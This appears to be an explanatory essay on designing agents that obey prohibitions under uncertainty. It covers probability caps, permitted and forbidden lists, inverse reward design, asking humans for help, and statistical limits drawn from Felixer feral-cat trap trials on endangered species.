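"Never delete a legal record" could mean that deleting one counts as a very large loss. It could also cap the probability of deleting one, whatever the gain. Or it could be an absolute rule that forbids a deletion if there is any chance that the file is a legal record. Suppose the loss is 1,000 points and the cap is 0.1%.

| File | Very large loss | Cap on probability | Absolute rule |
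|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% chance of being a legal record, gain of 1 point | Delete | Delete | Keep |
| 1% chance, gain of 1 point | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 1% chance, gain of 50 points | Delete | Keep | Keep |

On the first reading, a big enough gain can justify a bigger risk, which is reasonable only if the agent estimates gains correctly. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that an AI that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right. On a smaller scale, an agent that values one deletion at 50 times the usual amount may have made a mistake. A cap prevents such a mistake from justifying a larger risk, but it is hard to say why the cap should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%.

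A designer can also get something like a cap by limiting how much gains count. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives adds at most 100 points in total and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Saving enough people can then justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone innocent, but never a certain killing. A drawback is that an agent close to the maximum has almost nothing left to gain, so it becomes extremely averse to risk.

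### Absolute rules forbid almost everything

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem of how absolute rules should deal with uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, uses the example of promises. Almost anything you do has some chance of breaking a promise you have forgotten, so an absolute rule that applies to every possible breach forbids almost everything. Similarly, a court that could accept no risk of punishing an innocent person could never convict anyone. A software agent that uses softmax to estimate whether a file is protected would never delete a file under such a rule, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

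If the rule applied only when a violation was certain, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

A cap avoids both extremes, but repeated risks can add up to more than it allows. Smith and Jackson imagine two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Each group can be saved only by shooting the skier. This is allowed if the skier is a murderer and absolutely forbidden if the skier is innocent, meaning unaware of the danger. Suppose the cap is 10% and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is allowed, but shooting both carries an 11.6% chance of killing an innocent person. If the cap applies to each act separately, you may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one, because a single shot that kills both is one act carrying the full 11.6% risk. The company has the same problem, since 10,000 deletions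 that each carry just under a 0.1% risk would destroy about ten legal records.

The cap could instead apply to a series of acts. Huemer objects that a large country would then have to give up criminal trials, and that the proof needed to convict someone would depend on which other trials the jurors had served on. The objection seems weaker for software, because a company can decide in advance which agents share a cap and for how long. But the cap would be strict. If the agents are allowed a 1% chance per year of destroying any legal record, and they delete 10,000 files that year, each deletion can carry a risk of only one in a million.

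In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest capping the risk to each person rather than the total risk. This permits shooting both skiers. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a cap of 10% per person, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the man.

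Barrington proposes that the agent estimate how many violations each option would cause on average, round this to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and pick the option with the lowest result. If options tie, the agent picks the most valuable one. With a step of 0.01, a 0.4% chance of one violation rounds to zero and a 0.6% chance rounds to 0.01, so for a single deletion the method works like a cap of 0.5%. Unlike a cap on probability, it treats a small risk of a billion deaths as worse than the same risk of one. Barrington suggests using a smaller step as the agent takes more risks, to stop it from splitting a large risk into many small ones.

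Rounding a small risk to zero can lead to odd choices. In Barrington's example, a man has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will let many other people die. If an empty chamber comes up, firing will only frighten her. He would not fire if he knew the chamber was loaded, or if he knew it was empty. But if he doesn't know, he may round the 1% risk of killing Amber to zero and fire to save the others.

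Huemer notes that zero tolerance is more plausible when many actions have no chance of having the forbidden feature. "Never delete a legal record" doesn't meet this condition, but "never delete anything in the folder named Legal" comes close, and the operating system can enforce it. Under the second rule, the system checks a list instead of estimating a probability, but somebody has to keep the list complete.

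### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

An agent with a list of what is forbidden can act on anything else, so it may act on something protected if the list has no example of that class. If the agent instead has a list of what is permitted, it refuses everything else, and a missing example leads to a needless refusal.

Suppose a new messaging program creates 200 files of a kind that is on neither the forbidden list nor the permitted list. Ten are legal records and the rest are junk. An agent that deletes everything except what is on the forbidden list deletes all 200, including the records. An agent that deletes only what is on the permitted list keeps all 200, including the junk. If the loss from deleting a protected file is 1,000 times the gain from deleting a piece of junk, the forbidden list is better only if fewer than about one in 1,000 unlisted files is protected.

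A permitted list can also lead a system to act on something protected if an entry is too broad. For example, "temporary files" might include the only copy of a signed contract. The missing example is then a protected file that fits a permitted description.

An agent can learn a list of permitted actions by watching a mentor. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an agent designed by Kosoy that takes an action in a given situation only if it has seen its mentor do so. But in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that in the real world an agent probably never sees exactly the same situation twice. It has to judge which situations are similar enough for the mentor's example to apply, which brings back the uncertainty the list was meant to remove.

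### Inverse reward design

The designer of a reward can also forget something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Alice expects the robot to encounter only grass, dirt and targets, so her reward has no penalty for lava. A robot that optimizes this reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

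Their method treats the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants, rather than as a definition of it. It works as follows:

1. The robot considers many possible true rewards, including some that penalise lava and some that favour it.
2. For each one, it asks how likely Alice would have been to write the stated reward. It assumes that this probability is proportional to exp(βV). Here V is the true reward that a robot following the stated reward would earn, on average, in the setting Alice had in mind, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.
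3. That setting contained no lava. Possible rewards that differ only in how they value lava therefore give the same V, so the stated reward is no evidence about lava either way.
4. In a new place, the robot chooses the path that does best under the worst of the likely rewards.

Suppose a short route across lava is worth 5 points without counting the lava, and a detour is worth 3. Crossing the lava is equally likely to add 10 points, subtract 10 or make no difference. The short route is therefore worth 5 points on average, and a robot that maximised its average reward would take it. In the worst case the short route is worth −5 and the detour is still worth 3, so a cautious robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. The method needs this cautious planning as well as uncertainty about the reward.

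In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. It did this even without a lava detector, using 50 numerical measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some lava as target. The method also fails if none of the possible rewards is close to the true one.

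The cautious robot avoids anything new, so it would also drive around a pot of gold. If a list of forbidden things omits lava, a robot following it could drive into the lava, while a robot following a list of permitted things would avoid gold that the list left out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### When asking is worth its cost

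Suppose a lawyer can say for certain whether a file is a legal record, and each question subtracts H from the payoff. Asking is worth (1 − q)G − H on average. Asking is better than deleting without permission if q is above H/L, and better than keeping the file if q is below 1 − H/G. If H is a tenth of G and L is 1,000 times G, the agent should ask whenever q is between 0.01% and 90%. Being able to ask therefore makes the threshold for deleting without permission ten times stricter.

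Asking also largely solves the problem of the unknown label frequency, c. For scores between 0.005% and 0.05%, the right choice between deleting and keeping depended on c, but asking is the best choice for any c between 0.05 and 0.5. For the 4,000 files, asking reduces the gain by 400G, leaving a net gain of about 3,600G. Asking would still be better than deleting or keeping even if the lawyer overlooked one legal record in ten.

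However, the lawyer would have to review 4,000 files. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person's limited attention. It shows that an agent's uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide whether it should ask. For example, an agent that can do other work while it waits may do better to ask earlier. The best question for the person to answer first depends on all the waiting questions, so ranking them agent by agent is not optimal.

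The system should also consider whether people can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a language-model agent that compares the estimated values of asking and acting. When users could correct its answers later, it often estimated that asking first had no benefit. Acting without asking makes sense for a file with a backup but not for a permanent deletion.

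### Agents that ask too late

These calculations assume that the agent's estimate of q is roughly right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for handing a task to a stronger model and likewise finds that success depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its actual success rate.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied an agent in CoinRun that should get the coin but learns to run to the end of the level. They let the agent ask an expert for its next move when it was unsure which action to take. This helped, but the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Using an anomaly detector on the agent's internal representation of the scene to decide when to ask worked better, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

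To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for asking for help on levels where the coin had been moved, which real designers usually couldn't do. The first used the game's images and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used the agent's internal representation and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. They suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no measure of its internal uncertainty could detect that the coin had moved.

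*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. But random asking is a poor safeguard against a single irreversible act, because an agent that asks 10% of the time will miss 90% of the moments when it should ask.

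Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a model trained on 120 database tasks asked better questions on new database tasks and on software engineering tasks. Training on software engineering tasks also improved questions on database tasks. But learning to notice that a task lacks information may not help an agent that confidently mistakes a legal record for junk.

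Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking its mentor indefinitely or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough kind of rule, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero. Plaut and others (2025) extend this result to agents that must also earn a high reward. The assumption about similar situations fails when a protected thing looks just like a permitted one, as a quoll may look like a cat.

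### Which decisions should a person check?

An open-set classifier can make three kinds of mistake: accepting an unknown item as known, rejecting a known item, and confusing one known class with another. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) scores the risk of each separately. Its method, MPRisk, ranks the classifier's decisions by risk without changing them, so that a person can check the riskiest first.

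Suppose a Felixer classifies two animals as cats. It gives the first a 70% chance of being a cat, 29% of being a fox and 1% of being unknown, and the second a 90% chance of being a cat and 10% of being unknown. The first classification is more likely to be wrong (30% versus 10%), but mistaking a fox for a cat does no harm because both are targets. If the only harmful mistake is classifying an unknown animal as a cat, the second classification is ten times as risky.

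MPRisk calculates a weighted sum of the risks. For rejected items, it adds a penalty when the input is too poor to identify, since a blurred photograph of a known animal can look unknown. On one test with photographs of faces, the ranking scored 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with tuned weights, where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect.

But weights tuned for overall performance can leave the mistakes that matter most undetected. On a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the mistakes were needless rejections, and tuning favoured detecting those. The AUC was 0.90 for detecting needless rejections but 0.20 for detecting wrongly accepted unknowns, which is far worse than guessing. Erlygin and colleagues recommend choosing weights that reflect how serious each kind of mistake is in practice.

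MPRisk can also convert its scores into estimated probabilities of error. These differed from the actual error rates by an average of 2 percentage points on the best of seven tests and about 42 on the worst. If a wrongful action does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the probability of error is below about 0.1%. Even the smaller discrepancy is 20 times that threshold, which is too large for the system to decide alone.

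## How many tests would show that a system never acts on a protected category?

When a system's own probabilities are unreliable, its operators can run it on real cases and count its mistakes. No number of clean trials can prove that it will never make one, but a clean record does limit how often it is likely to. Suppose a Felixer would fire on a fraction p of the quolls that pass it. If the passes are independent, the chance that it spares n quolls in a row is

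(1 − p)^n.

This chance is tiny when p is large, so a long clean record is evidence against a large p. By convention, people rule out any p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a machine never fires in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its firing rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a firing. Shorter tests are easy to pass, since a machine that fires on 1 in 1,000 quolls has an 80% chance of sparing 226 in a row. If the machine fires once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out the same rate takes about 4,700 trials.

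Even 3,000 tests without a wrongful firing are consistent with about three wrongful firings in the next 3,000. Each test must also be an encounter with a member of the protected class. If quolls make up 1% of the animals on a track, about 300,000 animals have to walk by before 3,000 quolls do.

### Many passes by a few animals

Dunlop, Birch and colleagues (2020), in *Felixer™ feral cat grooming trap trials in the presence of northern quolls*, tested three Felixer traps in photo-only mode in the Pilbara, Western Australia. The traps identified 11 of 25 cat passes as targets and none of 226 passes by northern quolls, an endangered species. Dunlop and colleagues recommended treating the Felixer as safe around these quolls. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate at which the traps would identify passing quolls as targets is 1.3%.

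That limit assumes independent passes, but Dunlop and colleagues counted passes rather than quolls, and they noticed that some of the cats passed more than once. If the 226 passes came from 20 quolls, and each quoll's build and gait determined whether the machine would ever fire on it, the trial would amount to 20 independent tests, with an upper limit of 14%. The right figure is probably between the two limits, because one quoll can walk differently on different nights.

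In a trial at Perth Zoo, Chambers, Dunlop and Wayne (2020) recorded 793 passes by numbats, which are small endangered marsupials, with no false identifications. Their paper, *Felixer™ Grooming Trap Non-Target Safety Trial*, concluded that the machine presents no risk to numbats. For 793 independent passes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the false-identification rate. But the passes came from four captive adult males, and four independent tests would give a limit of 53%.

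The true rates may be far below the statistical limits if the bottom beam works as intended, because breaking it prevents the machine from firing. The numbat broke this beam in 776 of the 793 passes, and the Pilbara quolls broke only this beam 99% of the time. But in an early trial that Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019) describe in *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming “Trap”*, the machines wrongly identified 21 of 218 tammar wallabies as targets. Most of these mistakes happened at one installation where a rock blocked the bottom sensor, a problem that even a thousand passes at well-prepared sites would not have revealed.

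### What a pooled rate hides

Pedler and colleagues published the largest Felixer trial in December 2024, after 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert. They report a specificity of 99.93% from 17,425 events. About 16,300 of these events did not involve cats or foxes, and 11 of them were wrongful firings: nine at kangaroos, one at a tumbleweed and one at a greater bilby, a threatened marsupial. But about 70% of the 16,300 involved small rodents, vehicles or no visible animal.

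Bilbies passed the machines only about 164 times, so one firing is a rate of 0.6%, nine times the pooled rate. The upper limit is 2.9%. If the machines had fired at every bilby, the pooled specificity would still have been 98.9%. (The bilby was probably unharmed, because an average adult would have to swallow about one and a half doses to have an even chance of dying.)

*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports an earlier desert trial. The machines fired on 33 of 43 passing cats and on none of 1,024 other animals and objects, only one of which was a bilby.

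The largest set of results for individual protected species comes from *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023), which covers trials in the jarrah forests of Western Australia. The table gives upper limits calculated as if every pass were independent. "Targeted" includes animals that a machine in photo-only mode would have fired on.

| Trial | Protected animal | Passes | Times targeted | 95% upper limit |
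|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlop and colleagues | Northern quoll | 226 | 0 | 1.3% |
| Chambers and colleagues | Numbat | 793 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Moseby and colleagues | Greater bilby | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Pedler and colleagues | Greater bilby | 164 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Wayne and colleagues, standard setting | Numbat | 31 | 0 | 9.2% |
| Wayne and colleagues, standard setting | Western quoll | 325 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Wayne and colleagues, standard setting | Woylie | 1,697 | 18 | 1.6% |

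Australia's pesticide regulator nevertheless uses a pooled rate. According to CISS, operators must first run a Felixer in photo-only mode for at least two weeks, and may not load poison if it misidentifies more than 0.5% of off-target animals. A machine that makes no mistakes in 100 passes meets this rule, although its true error rate could be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 passes without a mistake.

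The regulator also exempts some species that tolerate the poison well, including the woylie, a critically endangered marsupial. It would take about 19 doses to kill one. In one forest trial with live poison, the machines fired at seven protected animals in 1,645 passes, a rate of 0.43%. Six of the seven were exempt, so Wayne and colleagues calculate the official rate as one in 1,645, or 0.06%. That total still includes 762 passes by exempt species, and leaving them out would raise the rate to 0.11%.

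A pooled rate also depends on which animals live nearby. In photo-only trials on the standard setting, the official rate met the rule in a part of the forest with few wallabies (0.10%) but not at a site the researchers had chosen because tammar wallabies were common there (1.5%).

### The price of caution

The Strzelecki machines fired on more cats on the standard setting than on the conservative one, but also on more kangaroos. They fired in five of 222 kangaroo passes (2.25%) on the standard setting and four of 979 (0.41%) on the conservative one. These counts are small, but the difference is probably real. If the setting made no difference, five or more of the nine firings would have occurred on the standard setting only about 1.4% of the time.

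For every 1,000 cats and 1,000 kangaroos that pass, the standard setting would hit about 200 more cats and 18 more kangaroos, though it would still miss about 600 of the cats. Whether hitting more cats justifies hitting more kangaroos depends on the harm to each species. A kangaroo would need ten or more doses to be in serious danger, while a more sensitive animal might die from one.

A needless refusal often does less harm than these percentages suggest, because cats come back. One cat that got into a fenced reserve passed a Felixer six times before it fired on the seventh pass. If a machine fires on 20% of passes, and each pass is independent, a cat has an 11% chance of getting past it ten times. Protected animals also come back, so at the observed rate of one firing in 164 passes, a bilby that walked by 100 times would have a 46% chance of being shot at.

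### Changes that restart the count

A record with no errors applies only to the settings and site that produced it. On the conservative setting, the forest machines spared all 933 woylies that passed, which puts the upper limit on the rate of targeting woylies at 0.3%. On the standard setting, they targeted 18 of 1,697, or 1.1%. The 0.3% limit was correct for the conservative setting, but anyone who relied on it after switching to the standard setting would have badly underestimated the rate.

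Sites can differ even more. The Strzelecki machines fired on none of the 52 dingoes that passed them. In a trial by the conservation group Bush Heritage, presented by Hall (2023), Felixers identified 5 of 17 dingoes as targets, and dingoes are sensitive to the poison. If the Strzelecki rate had been that high, 52 passes without a firing would have been practically impossible.

Software updates raise the same problem. The Strzelecki machines received 11 updates during the trial, so the trial totals combine results from several versions. The newest version, which has a recognition camera, fired on 44% of passing cats and made no wrongful firings in 601 nights of use. The older versions made 11 wrongful firings in about 4,700 nights. At that rate, they would have averaged 1.4 in 601 nights, with about a one-in-four chance of making none. The newest version's clean record is therefore encouraging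 but weak evidence that the camera reduces wrongful firings.

A larger trial of the upgraded machines ran for just over 12 months across 2025 and 2026 in the forests of Western Australia. Page reports that cat activity fell, but gives no error rates, and scientists are still analysing the data.

Reardon-Smith found that rangers usually train the recognition software at each new site until it stops making mistakes. This can produce a clean record by luck. Suppose the true error rate stays at 3% and the rangers test 100 passes after each round of training. Each test has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean test in 20 rounds is 62%. For a fair test, the rangers therefore need to fix the number of passes in advance and collect new ones after the last change to the software.

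### Neyman–Pearson classification

The same arithmetic can also help a designer choose a threshold. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the designer caps the rate of one type of error and minimises the other within that cap. For a prohibition, this means capping the rate of wrongful actions at some α and minimising needless refusals.

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule is best when the designer knows exactly how each class is distributed. For each combination of features, the designer divides its frequency in the permitted class by its frequency in the protected class. The system acts only if this ratio is above a threshold, which the designer sets as low as the cap allows.

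Real designers have only examples. They can train any classifier that scores how cat-like an animal is, then use it to score n held-out protected animals. If the machine fires only at animals that score above all n, it exceeds the cap α only if none of the n came from the most cat-like share α of the protected class, which has probability (1 − α)^n, the same expression as before. For 95% confidence, a cap of 5% requires 59 protected examples, a cap of 1% requires 299, and a cap of 0.1% requires 2,995. With fewer examples, this method can't guarantee the cap at that confidence unless the machine never fires.

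More examples allow a less cautious threshold. With 10,000 protected examples and a cap of 0.1%, the designer can let at most four score above the threshold and still be 95% confident that the true rate is within the cap. Letting ten score above it, which is 0.1% of the examples, would leave the true rate over the cap 58% of the time. Allowing four still spares fewer cats needlessly than setting the threshold above all 10,000.

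The threshold depends on the few most cat-like protected examples, so a labelling error can shift it a lot. If the designer has only 2,995 protected examples and one is a cat mislabelled as a koala, the machine may spare nearly every cat, though the error does not put koalas at greater risk.

A single cap for the whole protected class, like any pooled rate, can hide failures on a rare species. A machine could meet a cap of 0.1% while firing on every member of a species that makes up 0.1% of protected animals. The designer can avoid this by calculating a threshold for each species and using the highest. With 50 species, this takes about 3,000 examples per species, or 150,000 in total. Being 95% confident that all 50 caps hold at once takes about 6,900 per species, or 345,000 in total.

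### When the protected class is too rare to sample

Few endangered species will ever provide 3,000 independent passes. Testers can get more encounters by going where the animals are, as the researchers did with numbats at the zoo and woylies and wallabies in a fenced sanctuary. Wayne and colleagues say they used the zoo to get more quickly to 100 detections, the minimum for judging safety. But 100 detections without an error rule out only error rates above about 3%, and captive animals may not behave like wild ones.

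In photo-only mode, researchers can test for wrongful actions without causing any. A company could similarly let its agent mark files for deletion but block the deletions. It could also add legal records to the test folders, though 3,000 copies of the 50 records its lawyers have marked would be closer to 50 independent tests than to 3,000. Results from such tests may not carry over exactly to real use. On the conservative setting, the forest Felixers targeted 52% of passing cats in photo-only mode but 31% when loaded, with the same algorithm. Wayne and colleagues suspect that familiar cats kept walking calmly past the harmless machines, which made them easier to recognise.

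Testers can also stage the situations they think are most dangerous. All nine kangaroos that the Strzelecki machines fired on were moving slowly on all fours. Suppose 5% of kangaroo passes are like this, and a machine doesn't fire on any of 300 kangaroos that testers have coaxed into crawling past. It then fires on at most about 1% of crawling kangaroos, so wrongful firings on crawling kangaroos occur in at most 0.05% of all kangaroo passes. Testers would need about 6,000 ordinary passes to see 300 crawling kangaroos by chance. But the staged test provides no evidence about the other 95% of passes, and the 0.05% limit depends on the 5% estimate being right.

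A simulator can provide as many passes as the testers want, but a million clean ones would limit the error rate to about 3 in a million only inside the simulator. Several of the Felixer's known mistakes had causes that a programmer could easily have left out of a simulator, such as the rock in front of the sensor, the tumbleweed that rolled past in a dust storm, and the ground that staff had smoothed to look for cat tracks, which the bilby walked over. An adversarial search can't find failures whose causes the simulator leaves out. It also doesn't pick cases at random, so the share of them that fail isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use.

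Sometimes a common species can stand in for a rare one. On Kangaroo Island, Read and colleagues tested Felixers on chickens and turkeys, which are similar in shape to the malleefowl, a threatened ground-dwelling bird. Across the trial, Felixers wrongly identified 11 of 62 poultry as targets. Hall later reported that they had targeted one of four malleefowl, too small a sample to rule out any rate from about 1% to 75%. The poultry results were therefore a useful warning that four malleefowl alone could hardly have provided. If the Felixers had spared all the poultry, that would have been weaker evidence that malleefowl were safe, because the birds might still differ in size or gait.
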